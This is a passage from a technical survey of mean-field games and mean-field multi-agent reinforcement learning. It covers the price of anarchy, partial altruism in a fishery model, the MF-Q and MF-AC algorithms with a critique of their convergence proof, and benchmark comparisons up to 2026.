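A selfish agent treats $m$ as fixed, since its own effort is a negligible part of the average. Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives $1 - m - a = 0$, so its best response is $a = 1 - m$. In equilibrium the average must equal the effort each agent chooses, so $m = a$, and the only solution is $a = 1/2$. Each agent then earns $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 - \tfrac18 = \tfrac18$.

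A planner substitutes $m = a$ into the payoff before optimising. The payoff becomes $a - \tfrac32 a^2$, with derivative $1 - 3a$, so the best common effort is $a = 1/3$. Each agent then works less than in the selfish solution and earns $1/6$, which is a third more.

If all agents at the selfish solution cut their effort by 0.01, each would gain about 0.005, but an agent that made this cut alone would gain nothing. At the cooperative solution, everyone chooses $1/3$, and an agent can raise its payoff from $1/6$ to $2/9$ by switching alone to $2/3$, its best response. The exploitability of the cooperative solution is therefore $1/18$, while that of the selfish solution is zero. Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues call the gain from deviating alone from the social optimum the price of instability.

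So a mean-field equilibrium need not be cooperative. In this game, an algorithm that drives exploitability to zero moves the population away from cooperation, and as in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, there is no better equilibrium to select.

Agents can fail to reach even that one equilibrium. If they expect an average of 0.2, they all choose 0.8. If they then expect 0.8, they all choose 0.2, and the cycle repeats forever. If they instead expect the average over all past rounds, their choices converge to 0.5. A later section covers which learning algorithms provably converge.

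### How much selfishness costs

Researchers first used the term "price of anarchy" for games in which drivers or data packets choose their own routes. Carmona, Graves and Tan (2018), in *Price of Anarchy for Mean Field Games*, extended it to large populations:

$$\text{PoA} = \frac{\text{cost per agent in the worst mean-field equilibrium}}{\text{cost per agent under the planner's solution}}.$$

The ratio is never below 1, and it equals 1 when the selfish outcome is as good as the cooperative one. The effort example has payoffs instead of costs, so we divide the cooperative payoff by the selfish one, and the price of anarchy is $\tfrac16 \div \tfrac18 = \tfrac43$. This ratio depends on where zero is set on the payoff scale. Adding 1 to every agent's payoff would change nobody's decision, but it would reduce the ratio to about 1.04. Ratios from different games are therefore comparable only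 if zero is a meaningful baseline in each game.

The three researchers obtained exact results for linear-quadratic games, in which states respond linearly to actions and costs are quadratic. In a simplified version of their model, each agent steers a number $x$, such as its distance from a target, by an action $a$. The number drifts at the rate $b_1 x + \bar b_1 \bar x + b_2 a$ plus noise, where $\bar x$ is the population average, and the agent pays

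$$\tfrac12\big[\,q x^2 + \bar q\,(x - s\bar x)^2 + r a^2\,\big]$$

per unit of time, with a similar cost at the end. The coefficient $\bar b_1$ measures how strongly the crowd's average pulls on each agent, and $s$ sets which multiple of the average an agent would like to be near.

The selfish and cooperative solutions turn out to treat an agent's own distance from the average in exactly the same way. They differ only in how hard the agents push back against the average itself. If $u_t$ and $w_t$ are suitably scaled measures of that push in the selfish and the cooperative solution, the extra cost of selfishness is

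$$\frac{B}{2}\int_0^T (u_t - w_t)^2\,\bar x_t^{\,2}\,dt,$$

with $B$ a positive constant and $\bar x_t$ the average in the selfish solution. Since the integrand is a square, selfishness is free only if the two pushes match at every moment or the average starts at zero and stays there.

In the simplified model with $\bar b_1 = 0$ and an average that does not start at zero, a match requires $\bar q\,s(1-s) = 0$ and the same for the final cost. This holds if agents do not care about the average at all, or if $s = 1$, where they want to be close to it, as in a flock. Agents in a flock do affect one another, but a small shift of the average helps those on one side as much as it hurts those on the other. If agents instead want to be near half the average, the effects no longer cancel and the price of anarchy rises above 1. When the average also pulls on the agents' movement ($\bar b_1 > 0$), both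 pushes must be equal and constant in time, which takes a coincidence among the coefficients.

How high the price of anarchy can go depends on the kind of interaction. It tends to 1 as the cost of acting grows ($r \to \infty$), and to infinity as the pull of the average grows ($\bar b_1 \to \infty$). The steps of the proof explain the second limit. For most of the period, the selfish agents push back about half as hard as the planner would. That is just enough to stop the average from diverging, so they keep making large corrections throughout. The planner's population brings the average close to zero almost at once and can then push less. The planner's cost grows in proportion to $\bar b_1$, while the selfish cost grows at least in proportion to its square.

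There is thus no general bound on how much worse off selfishness can make a large population, even in this simple class of games. But Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues mention a mean-field model of electric vehicle charging whose equilibrium is fully efficient.

### Between selfish and cooperative

Many situations lie between the two extremes. In mean-field-type games, for example, several planners each control a large population and compete with each other, as when rival companies direct their own fleets on the same roads. The agents within each population cooperate, and the solution between populations is a Nash equilibrium.

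Suppose that $K$ planners divide the agents of the effort example equally. Planner $k$ knows that its own agents make up a share $1/K$ of the average, so its condition for the best effort is $1 - m - a_k/K - a_k = 0$. When all planners choose alike, this gives

$$a = \frac{1}{2 + 1/K}.$$

One planner chooses an effort of 1/3. Two planners each choose 0.4, and their agents earn 0.16 each. Ten choose about 0.476, and with more planners the effort approaches the selfish 1/2. Cooperation within groups helps little when there are many groups, because each planner ignores the harm to other planners' agents.

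Another possibility is that every agent is partly altruistic. Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues introduced $\lambda$-interpolated mean-field games for this case. An agent pays

$$\lambda f_0(x,\mu) + (1-\lambda) f_0(x,\mu'),$$

where $\mu$ is the crowd's actual distribution, which the agent cannot change, and $\mu'$ is the distribution that its own policy would produce. At $\lambda = 1$ this is a mean-field game and at $\lambda = 0$ it is mean-field control. In between, the agent acts as if a share $1-\lambda$ of the crowd would copy whatever it does. They proved, under their assumptions, that the equilibrium exists, is unique and changes continuously with $\lambda$, so a gradual shift in attitudes produces no sudden jump in behaviour.

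In the effort example the agent maximises $a\big(1 - \lambda m - (1-\lambda)a\big) - a^2/2$. The derivative is zero when $1 - \lambda m - 2(1-\lambda)a - a = 0$, and putting in $m = a$ gives

$$a = \frac{1}{3-\lambda}.$$

An agent that counts a share $1-\lambda$ of the harm it does to others reaches the same effort. At $\lambda = 0.5$, agents count half of this harm. Their effort is 0.4 and their payoff is 0.16, which recovers 84% of the payoff lost through selfish behaviour. At $\lambda = 0.9$, they count only a tenth of the harm and still recover 27%. The first increases in the share counted have the largest effect because the payoff curve flattens out near the optimum.

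The third possibility is a population with a selfish share $p$ and a cooperating share $1-p$. The cooperators choose the policy that is best for their own group, given what the selfish agents do. Dayanıklı and Laurière (2024) solved linear-quadratic versions of this model and of the partly altruistic one in *How can the tragedy of the commons be prevented?* (They call $\lambda$ the level of altruism, but in their equations, as here, a higher $\lambda$ means more selfishness.) Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues had studied a simpler variant of the mixed population, in which the cooperators follow the plan that would be best if everyone followed it.

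With $p = 0.5$ in the effort example, a selfish agent still chooses $1 - m$, while the cooperators, who make up half the average, choose $(1-m)/1.5$. Solving for $m$ gives efforts of 6/11 for the selfish agents and 4/11 for the cooperators, with an average of 5/11. The selfish agents earn 0.149 and the cooperators 0.132. Both earn more than they would in an entirely selfish population, but the selfish agents gain more from the cooperators' restraint than the cooperators do.

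| Population in the effort example | Average effort | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| All selfish | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| Half selfish, half cooperating | 0.455 | 0.140 |
| Everyone half altruistic ($\lambda = 0.5$) | 0.400 | 0.160 |
| All cooperating | 0.333 | 0.167 |

The same total amount of altruism achieves far more when everyone has some. Part of the difference comes from how the model defines a cooperator. If the cooperators also cared about the selfish agents' payoffs, they would cut their effort to 0.2, and the average effort would fall to 0.4, the same as when everyone is half altruistic. But they would earn only 0.10 each, while the selfish agents would earn 0.18. The average payoff would still be 0.14, because dividing effort unevenly is wasteful.

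A designer can also leave the agents selfish and change the game. In the effort example, a charge of 1/3 per unit of effort changes the best response to $a = 1 - m - 1/3$, and the equilibrium becomes 1/3. If the revenue goes back to the agents in equal shares, each earns the cooperative payoff of 1/6. Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues work out such corrections for their general model, some to reproduce the cooperative costs and others to reproduce the cooperative behaviour. Their formula for matching the costs contains the value function of the cooperative problem, so the designer must solve that problem before setting the incentives.

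### A fishery with altruists

*Cooperation, Competition, and Common Pool Resources in Mean Field Games* (Dayanıklı and Laurière, 2025) applies both mixed models to a fishery. Fishing is the standard example of the tragedy of the commons, in which people acting in their own interest ruin a resource they all depend on. A mean-field game describes the extreme case, in which no single fisher affects the stock.

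Each fisher has a current effort $X$ and decides how fast to raise or lower it. The fish stock $K$, measured as a fraction of what the sea would hold without fishing, changes according to

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = 0.75\,K(1-K) - K\bar X,$$

where the first term is regrowth and the second is the total catch at average effort $\bar X$. If $\alpha$ is the rate at which a fisher changes its effort, its profit per unit of time is

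$$(2 - K\bar X)\,KX - 0.5X - 0.05X^2 - 0.5\alpha^2.$$

Here $KX$ is the fisher's catch and $2 - K\bar X$ is the price of fish, which falls as the total catch grows. The remaining terms are the costs of fishing and of changing effort.

The simulations start with a stock of 0.7 and an average effort of 1, and run for 4 units of time. At first, the fishers catch 0.7 per unit of time while the stock regrows by only about 0.16, so effort has to fall quickly. Any constant effort above 0.75 would eventually wipe out the fish, and holding the stock at 0.5 requires an effort of 0.375. Dayanıklı and Laurière set a warning level of 0.3 for the stock, based on a World Wildlife Fund report under which 25 to 35% of the unfished level is cause for concern.

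The fish stock drops below the warning line when all fishers are selfish and stays at around 0.5 when all cooperate. The table compares the two ways of mixing selfishness and cooperation.

| Selfishness ($\lambda$ or $p$) | Every fisher partly altruistic | Some fishers selfish, the rest cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | around 0.5 | around 0.5 |
| 0.3 | above 0.3 | above 0.3 |
| 0.5 | above 0.3 | below 0.3 |
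| 0.7 | above 0.3 | below 0.3 |
| 1 | below 0.3 | below 0.3 |

The stock stays above the line if every fisher is 30% altruistic ($\lambda = 0.7$), but not if 30% of the fishers cooperate fully and the rest are selfish ($p = 0.7$), or even if half of them do. This is because the selfish fishers free ride. When they make up 30% of the population, for example, they increase their effort and the cooperators cut theirs further to protect the stock. In the effort example, cooperators instead work slightly more when selfish agents are present.

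These figures come from one set of illustrative parameters that were not fitted to a real fishery. The researchers proved that each mixed model has a unique equilibrium when the time horizon is short enough. For longer horizons, they computed solutions by averaging over repeated rounds. The model assigns no value to fish left in the sea at the end of the period, so it covers depletion only during that period.

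The cooperating fishers maximise only the profits of fishers. They catch less partly to preserve the stock and partly to keep the price up, as a cartel would. The objective does not include the people who buy the fish. The fish also benefit in this case, but the social optimum of a mean-field model is optimal only for the agents and rewards that its designer included.

Dayanıklı and Laurière motivate their models with the work of Elinor Ostrom, whose field studies found that communities often avoid the tragedy of the commons through local governance and mutual restraint. The models contain no governance, however. The modeller fixes both $\lambda$ and $p$, and no fisher's attitude changes in response to what the others do or how much the fisher earns. The results therefore indicate how much altruism a shared stock needs, given these parameters, but not how a population would acquire it or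 whether it would last. In the half-selfish population of the effort example, a cooperator earns 0.132 and could earn 0.149 by turning selfish, so cooperation would erode if agents were free to switch.

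## 2018: The mean-field actor-critic algorithm

The methods in the last section assume that the crowd's transition rules and rewards are known. In *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018) applied averaging to agents that know neither and learn by trial and error. Their groups are finite, and each agent responds to the average of its neighbours' actions instead of the distribution of everyone's states. They proposed two algorithms, mean-field Q-learning (MF-Q) and mean-field actor-critic (MF-AC), which share the same kind of critic.

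### From many neighbours to one average

The full Q-function of agent $i$ takes every agent's action as input. Yang and colleagues begin by assuming that it is an average of terms that each involve only one neighbour:

$$Q_i(s,\mathbf{a}) = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{k \in \mathcal{N}(i)} Q_i(s, a_i, a_k).$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is the set of agent $i$'s neighbours and $N_i$ is their number. The designer chooses which agents count as neighbours, for example those in adjacent cells. Agents further apart still affect one another through chains of neighbours.

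The next step writes actions as vectors. If there are $D$ actions, action $d$ becomes a "one-hot" vector with a 1 in position $d$ and zeros elsewhere. The average of the neighbours' vectors is the mean action $\bar a_i$, which lists the share of neighbours taking each action. If three of four neighbours choose "up" and one chooses "down", the mean action is $(0.75, 0.25)$. Each neighbour's action is the mean plus a deviation:

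$$a_k = \bar a_i + \delta_k, \qquad \sum_k \delta_k = 0.$$

In the example, each "up" deviates from the mean by $(0.25, -0.25)$ and the single "down" by $(-0.75, 0.75)$, so the four deviations add up to zero. A Taylor expansion around the mean action then gives

$$Q_i(s,\mathbf{a}) = Q_i(s,a_i,\bar a_i) + \nabla Q_i \cdot \Big[\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_k \delta_k\Big] + \frac{1}{2N_i}\sum_k \delta_k^{\top} H_k\, \delta_k .$$

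The first-order term vanishes because the deviations cancel. In the remainder, $H_k$ is the matrix of second derivatives at a point between the mean action and $a_k$. If the gradient of $Q_i$ changes at a rate of at most $M$, each product $\delta_k^{\top} H_k \delta_k$ lies between $-2M$ and $2M$. Yang and colleagues drop these products, arguing that they tend to cancel among similar agents, and obtain

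$$Q_i(s,\mathbf{a}) \approx Q_i(s, a_i, \bar a_i).$$

The critic now needs the state, the agent's own action and $D$ shares, however many neighbours there are.

### What the average loses

The cancellation argument is shaky. If $Q_i$ curves upwards in every direction, all the products are positive and cannot cancel, and having more neighbours does not tighten the bound. But with discrete actions the argument is unnecessary. For a given state and own action, the pairwise Q-function has only $D$ values, $q_1, \dots, q_D$, one for each action the neighbour might take. A linear function passes through all of them, and averaging the values of a linear function gives the same result as applying it to the average:

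$$\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_k Q_i(s,a_i,a_k) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \bar a_{i,d}\; q_d .$$

Suppose a neighbour that goes up is worth 2 and one that goes down is worth −2. If three go up and one goes down, their average value is 1. Their average action is 75% up and 25% down, and its value is also $0.75 \times 2 - 0.25 \times 2 = 1$. Using the average action therefore leaves no remainder, so any loss of accuracy comes from the pairwise assumption.

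That assumption rules out rewards that depend on combinations of neighbours. Suppose an agent with four neighbours receives a reward of 1 if its left and right neighbours both act, and 0 otherwise. The mean action is the same whether only the left and right neighbours act or only the upper and lower ones do, because half the neighbours are active in both cases. A critic given only the mean action must therefore assign both cases the same value, although their rewards differ. If the neighbours act at random, the two active neighbours are equally likely to be any of six pairs, and only one pair earns the reward, so the critic learns a value of 1/6 for that mean action.

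Here, the right neighbour's action matters only if the left neighbour also acts. The pairwise formula cannot represent this, even if it distinguishes between the neighbours, because it is a sum with one term per neighbour.

In practice, the algorithms lose less than the formula suggests because they use a neural network for $Q_i(s,a_i,\bar a_i)$, which does not have to be linear in the mean action. The network can represent a reward for having at least three active neighbours, for example, which no pairwise sum can. But it cannot represent which neighbours acted, so the method relies on the anonymity assumption of mean-field games within each neighbourhood.

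### The MF-Q and MF-AC updates

An agent's best action depends on its neighbours' actions, which depend in turn on what their own neighbours do. MF-Q breaks this circle by starting from the previous mean action. Each agent draws an action from a Boltzmann policy,

$$\pi_i(a_i \mid s,\bar a_i) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q_i(s,a_i,\bar a_i)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q_i(s,a',\bar a_i)\big)},$$

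where $\beta = 1/T$ is the inverse of the temperature. The agents compute new mean actions from these draws and can repeat both steps before they act. (Yang and colleagues print $-\beta$, which would favour the worst actions if $\beta$ is positive. Ma, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the positive sign.) After acting, each agent observes its reward and the next state and makes the update

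$$Q_i(s,a_i,\bar a_i) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a_i,\bar a_i) + \alpha\big[r_i + \gamma\, v_i(s')\big],$$

$$v_i(s') = \sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i \mid s',\bar a_i)\; \mathbb{E}_{\bar a_i \sim \pi_{-i}}\big[Q_i(s',a_i,\bar a_i)\big].$$

The value $v_i(s')$ replaces the equilibrium value in Nash Q-learning, so no agent has to compute an equilibrium from a payoff table. When a neural network estimates $Q_i$, training minimises the squared difference between $Q_i$ and the bracketed target. The agents learn from a buffer of past steps, including the mean actions, and compute the target with a slowly changing copy of the network to keep the target stable.

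*Hypernetwork-based approach for optimal composition design in partially controlled multi-agent systems* (2025) points out that relying on the previous mean action can delay the agents' responses to one another. When all agents react to what the others have just done, their actions can swing back and forth, as the harvesters' effort did between 0.2 and 0.8 in the last section.

MF-AC keeps the critic and replaces the Boltzmann policy with a separate network, the actor $\pi_{\theta_i}$. Its parameters follow the sampled gradient

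$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J \approx \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_{\theta_i}(a_i \mid s)\; Q_i(s,a_i,\bar a_i).$$

MF-AC weights this gradient by the Q-value instead of the temporal-difference error. If all Q-values are positive, each update makes the sampled action more likely, and better actions are favoured only because their updates are larger. This makes learning noisier. But the actor takes only the state as input, so a trained MF-AC agent, unlike an MF-Q agent, does not have to observe its neighbours' latest actions.

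Yang and colleagues describe MF-AC as on-policy, meaning that it learns from the behaviour of its current policy, but their pseudocode trains it on a buffer of old steps.

### A grid of nine agents

Yang and colleagues illustrate MF-Q with nine agents on a 3×3 grid whose opposite edges join, so each agent has four neighbours. Each agent points up or down, and there is only one state. An agent receives a reward of −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 when 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of its neighbours point the same way as it does.

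A table over all joint actions would need $2^9 = 512$ entries per agent. The mean-field table needs ten, because there are two possible actions of its own and five possible shares of neighbours pointing up. Suppose an agent points down, all its neighbours do the same, and its current estimate for this case is 0.82. It receives 2, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate becomes

$$0.82 + 0.1 \times (2 - 0.82) = 0.938.$$

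(Yang and colleagues label this entry with an up arrow, apparently by mistake.) Each further visit closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so after 20 visits the estimate is about 1.86. Once all agents point the same way, each earns the maximum of 2 and none has a reason to change.

The example does not test the approximation, because the reward is exactly pairwise. Each neighbour contributes 2 if it points the same way as the agent and −2 if it does not, and the agent receives the average. The game does have an equilibrium selection problem. If one row points down and the other two point up, agents in the row pointing down get 0 and would still get 0 after switching, while the others get 1 and would get less by switching. This is therefore also a Nash equilibrium, but the average reward is only 0.67.

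### The convergence proof

Yang and colleagues present a proof that, under certain assumptions, MF-Q's estimates converge to the Q-values of a Nash equilibrium in any Markov game with finitely many states. They offer no such proof for MF-AC, whose actor learns by a different rule.

The convergence guarantee assumes that rewards are bounded, that agents keep trying every action in every state, and that their policies become greedy as the temperature falls to zero. It also requires the stage-game condition from Nash Q-learning (a global optimum or a saddle point), so it too does not cover a junction where two vehicles must take turns. Yang and colleagues call this condition strong and report that learning converged in practice without it.

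The proof splits the error in an update into two parts:

$$r + \gamma v^{\text{MF}} - Q_* = \big[r + \gamma v^{\text{Nash}} - Q_*\big] + \gamma\big(v^{\text{MF}} - v^{\text{Nash}}\big).$$

The bracketed term is the error of Nash Q-learning, which shrinks under the stage-game condition. The rest vanishes only if the value of the agents' actual play, $v^{\text{MF}}$, approaches the equilibrium value. To show this, Yang and colleagues rely on a proposition that the Boltzmann responses form a contraction, a map that brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed factor. Applying a contraction repeatedly leads to the same fixed point from any starting point, so the mean actions would settle.

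Their appendix works out when this holds for two actions. A Boltzmann probability changes by at most $1/(4T)$ per unit of difference between the two Q-values. If the Q-function changes at a rate of at most $K$, the map multiplies distances by at most $K/(2T)$. The argument therefore needs

$$T > \frac{K}{2},$$

which keeps the policies fairly random. But the agents can only become greedy if $T$ falls to zero, so the proof's requirements contradict each other unless $K$ also vanishes. The wording makes this easy to miss. The proposition asks for a "sufficiently low temperature $\beta$", while the appendix ends by requiring the temperature to be large. Since $\beta$ multiplies the Q-values in the policy, a low $\beta$ is a high temperature.

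The derivation also has a gap because it varies an agent's own action and holds the mean action fixed, while the proof requires the response to the mean action to be a contraction. If agents have only two actions, redoing the calculation with the mean action gives the same threshold, but the contradiction remains.

The 3×3 grid shows what the threshold means. If a share $u$ of an agent's neighbours point up, pointing up is worth $4u - 2$ and pointing down is worth $2 - 4u$. Both change at the rate $K = 4$, so the contraction needs $T > 2$. Suppose every agent responds to the expected share of neighbours pointing up. That share must then satisfy

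$$u = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(8u-4)/T}}.$$

At temperatures above 2, the only solution is $u = 1/2$, where every agent chooses at random and earns 0 on average. At $T = 1$ there are also solutions near 0.98 and 0.02, where nearly all agents point the same way and earn about 1.84. In this game, the contraction holds only at temperatures where the agents fail to coordinate, because a contraction can have only one fixed point and the agents can coordinate in two equally good ways, all up or all down.

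Keeping the temperature high gives convergence to a single outcome, but that outcome is partly random. This argument for convergence no longer applies if the designer lowers the temperature. Laurière lists a related remedy for mean-field games, an entropy penalty that makes best responses smoother.

Later papers have built on the proof without settling the issue. In *Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, Ganapathi Subramanian, Poupart and colleagues (2020) adopt the same assumptions and refer to the same proposition. They also allow for error in the mean-field approximation, so they prove only that the estimates come within some distance of the Nash values, but they do not discuss the temperature. Ma and colleagues cite the convergence of the policies as proven.

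### The experiments of 2018

Yang and colleagues tested their algorithms on three tasks. In Gaussian Squeeze, each of $N$ agents picks a whole number from 0 to 9, and the group's score depends on the sum $x$:

$$G(x) = x\, e^{-(x-400)^2/200^2}.$$

"Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" compares the task to traffic controllers who each send some vehicles onto a main road and want to fill it without causing congestion. All methods did well with 100 agents. With 500 and with 1,000, MF-Q and MF-AC still found a good allocation after a few iterations, MF-Q sooner. All four baselines failed to learn at those sizes, including independent Q-learning and Recursive FMQ, the most successful method in the climbing game.

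The 100-agent version is easier than it looks. The score is highest when the agents' choices add up to about 445, and random choices by 100 agents add up to 450 on average, so the agents score within a few per cent of the maximum without learning anything. Random choices by 500 agents add up to about 2,250, where the score is practically zero.

The fourth baseline was a version of MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), which Lowe and colleagues published in 2017. Its centralised critic takes every agent's action as input. For 1,000 agents with ten actions each, that is 10,000 numbers in one-hot form, compared with ten for the mean action. Yang and colleagues attributed MADDPG's poor performance mainly to exploration noise. If a tenth of 1,000 agents explore at random and the rest choose 0, the sum fluctuates by about 50 from one step to the next, while a single agent can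 change it by at most 9. The critic has to detect that small effect among a thousand fluctuating inputs. The mean action combines them into the one quantity that matters here, since the sum is $N$ times the average choice.

The second task was the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism. Each of 400 agents on a 20×20 grid is a "spin" that points up or down and gets a higher reward for matching its four neighbours. Yang and colleagues compared MF-Q with a conventional physics simulation at different temperatures. In both, most spins were aligned at a temperature of 0.9, patches formed around 1.2, and order broke down above that. They report being the first to solve the model with model-free reinforcement learning, which has no access to the energy function. But the reward is again exactly pairwise, so the match confirms that the agents learn correctly but does not test the mean-field approximation.

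The Battle game is a harder test, because it matters which neighbour takes which action. Two armies of 64 agents fight on a grid. An agent gains 5 for killing an enemy and 0.2 for attacking one. It loses 0.005 for each move and 0.1 for attacking an empty cell or being hit. Yang and colleagues trained four algorithms by self-play for 2,000 rounds and then matched them against each other for another 2,000. MF-Q won clearly, and even independent Q-learning did much better than MF-AC. The ranking was the same with 8, 144 and 256 agents. Yang and colleagues left out MADDPG because its critic needs a fixed number of inputs and agents die during the game.

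Yang and colleagues suggest that replaying shuffled past experience makes Q-learning more stable. They also suspect that Q-learning's tendency to overestimate values helps agents find good responses while all the agents are still changing their behavior, much as optimism helped in the climbing game. They did not test either explanation separately.

None of these experiments measured exploitability, so an army with a high win rate might still lose easily to an opponent it hadn't met. A team can also win even when its members' interests differ. Ma and colleagues used a Battle game in which only the agent that lands the fatal blow gets the large reward. They observed that agents were reluctant to attack first, although the team needed someone to do it.

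### When neighbours are not alike

Several extensions restore some of the detail that a single average removes. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues divide the neighbours into $M$ types and keep one mean action for each:

$$Q_i(s,\mathbf{a}) \approx Q_i(s, a_i, \bar a_i^{1}, \dots, \bar a_i^{M}).$$

A small game shows the benefit of dividing neighbours into types. An agent receives 2 for pointing the same way as both its left and top neighbours, but −2 if it points the same way as both its right and bottom neighbours, even if it also matches the first pair. In one arrangement, the left and top neighbours point up and the other two point down, so the agent should choose up. In the reverse arrangement, it should choose down. Half the neighbours point up in both arrangements, so MF-Q has only one table entry per action to cover both. After meeting the first arrangement twice, it values up at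 0.38 and down at −0.38, and it wrongly chooses up when the second one appears. With left and top as one type and right and bottom as another, the agent has separate entries for each arrangement and makes no mistake.

Using more types brings the estimate closer to the full Q-function but requires more computation. With one type per agent, the approximation loses nothing. If the types are unknown, the algorithm infers them by clustering agents according to their recent actions.

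In a Battle game with four teams of 72 agents, each team earned the most reward for killing members of one particular rival team. The multi-type version of MF-Q won 60% of 1,000 games. MF-AC had the worst training results of the four algorithms and never reached a positive total reward.

*Partially Observable Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) deals with agents that cannot see all their neighbours. Each agent keeps a probability distribution over the mean action and updates it with the actions it observes. For example, suppose the two actions are up and down, and the agent starts as if it had seen each once. After it sees three neighbours go up and one go down, its expected share of ups is 4/6, slightly closer to one half than the observed 3/4.

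The agent then acts on samples from this distribution. The noise helps it explore, which matters because Guo and colleagues (2019) had found that MF-Q got stuck at local optima in many settings. The method outperformed the baselines in three large games. When agents see everyone within a fixed radius, the estimates also provably stay close to the Nash Q-values under a common set of assumptions.

*Partially Observable Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based on Graph-Attention* (2023) uses a learned attention mechanism to select the neighbours that matter. In *Decentralized Mean Field Games*, Ganapathi Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues drop the requirement that all agents be indistinguishable and learn the same policy.

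Ma and colleagues replace the plain average with a weighted one. An agent computes how much its policy would change if one neighbour's action replaced the mean action, and weights that neighbour in proportion to the change. A single attacker among twenty neighbours makes up 5% of the plain average but can get a much larger weight here. However, the weights depend only on a neighbour's action, so two neighbours that take the same action get the same weight. The method would still fail to distinguish left and right from upper and lower in the earlier example.

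In 64-against-64 battles, the weighted version beat MF-Q, which beat independent Q-learning. Random weights did worse than the plain average, so uneven weighting alone does not explain the gain.

Ma and colleagues also trained agents in armies of 64, then deployed them in larger armies against MF-Q armies trained at the larger size. The weighted version won nearly every battle at 100 against 100 and 32% of battles at 400 against 400. MF-Q performed worst at the new sizes and needed retraining. So a policy that works at one army size may fail at a larger one, even though MF-Q's network accepts any number of neighbours.

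### Where MF-AC stands in 2026

The comparison by Ma and colleagues includes MF-Q but not MF-AC, and its other mean-field baseline dates from 2022. A more recent comparison in *Mean-Field Diffuser* (Li, Wang and Jin, 2026) also leaves out MF-AC. It covers offline learning, in which agents learn only from recorded data, and uses versions of all three tasks from 2018. The table gives results for 1,000 agents trained on data from half-trained policies, on a scale where random play scores 0 and an expert policy scores 100.

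| Method | Ising model | Battle | Gaussian Squeeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| MF-Diffuser | 87.9 | 75.8 | 83.5 |
| MF-CDMs-RL | 84.6 | 68.4 | 79.2 |
| Oryx | 82.0 | 65.4 | 76.5 |
| MF-Q (offline version) | 83.5 | 62.1 | 71.6 |
| MA-TD3+BC | 51.8 | 57.5 | 44.7 |

MF-Diffuser, the researchers' own method, plans by generating whole trajectories for the population from random noise. MF-CDMs-RL is a related method, and Oryx is a sequence model. MF-Q is still competitive on the Ising model but trails all three on the other tasks, even though MF-Q policies produced the data. With expert data, MF-Q scored slightly higher than MF-Diffuser on the Ising model (94.3 against 93.5), but MF-Diffuser scored higher when the data came from a different algorithm.

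The mean-field idea held up better than the 2018 algorithms. When Li and colleagues removed the interaction with the population from MF-Diffuser, its score fell by 25 points on average, and by 41 on Gaussian Squeeze.

The method in the table most similar to MF-AC is MA-TD3+BC, an actor-critic method that Li and colleagues gave a critic of the form $Q_i(s,a_i,\bar a_i)$. It scores below MF-Q on every task, as MF-AC did in the 2018 Battle game. This is only indirect evidence about MF-AC, because the two actor-critic methods differ in other ways and the data favour MF-Q. MF-AC has had more influence as a starting point for other methods, such as RoMFAC (2022), which trains its actor to withstand corrupted observations.

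## From 2019: Which mean-field learning algorithms provably converge, and to what

A mean-field equilibrium pairs a policy with the population distribution it produces, which suggests a simple way to search for one. The search starts with a guess at the distribution, and one agent learns its best response to it. The next round starts from the distribution that would arise if everyone adopted that response. Each round is an ordinary single-agent problem, so any standard algorithm can do the learning. Guo and colleagues combined this loop with Q-learning in 2019. Much of the theory since then concerns when the loop converges and to what.

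### A loop that flips forever

Suppose commuters choose between a wide road and a narrow one. If a share $m$ takes the wide road, each driver there earns $1.5 - m$, and each driver on the narrow road earns $1 - (1-m) = m$. The only equilibrium is $m = 0.75$, where every driver earns 0.75.

The loop does not reach it. If everyone starts on the narrow road, the reward is 0 there and 1.5 on the wide road, so the best response is to take the wide road. Once everyone does, the reward is 0.5 on the wide road and would be 1 on the narrow one, so everyone switches back. The commuters alternate forever, with an average reward of 0.25.

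Better learning would not help, because the agent already finds the exact best response in every round. The trouble is that this response jumps from all commuters taking the wide road if $m$ was just below 0.75 to none taking it if $m$ was just above. Cui and Koeppl (2021), in *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the problem is general, since with finitely many states and actions the exact loop is never a contraction unless it gives the same result for every distribution.

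### Smoothing the responses

Their remedy is entropy regularisation. Agents receive a bonus for randomising, which turns the exact best response into a Boltzmann policy with some temperature $T$. In the road game, the share on the wide road in the next round becomes

$$m' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(1.5 - 2m)/T}}.$$

A change in $m$ now changes $m'$ by at most $1/(2T)$ times as much, so the loop is a contraction whenever $T > 1/2$. The proof for MF-Q has the same kind of threshold.

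Smoothing biases the result. At $T = 0.6$ the loop settles with 61% of commuters on the wide road instead of the exact equilibrium's 75%, and at $T = 1$ with 58%. The 61% split is only an approximate equilibrium, because a commuter could gain about 0.11 by always taking the wide road. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 would move the smoothed equilibrium to 71%, but the loop no longer reaches it and jumps between about 1% and almost 100%.

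In this game the bias helps the group. The social optimum is 62.5% on the wide road, so the commuters earn slightly more at 61% than at the true equilibrium. But smoothing pulls the population towards an even split wherever the social optimum lies, so in another game it could make the outcome worse.

*Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) applies contraction arguments to games in which agents maximise their long-run average reward instead of a discounted sum.

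### When crowding is unattractive

Other methods find the exact equilibrium, provided that the game is monotone. For a game with one state, this means that any two distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ over actions satisfy

$$\sum_a \big(r(a,\mu) - r(a,\nu)\big)\big(\mu(a) - \nu(a)\big) \le 0.$$

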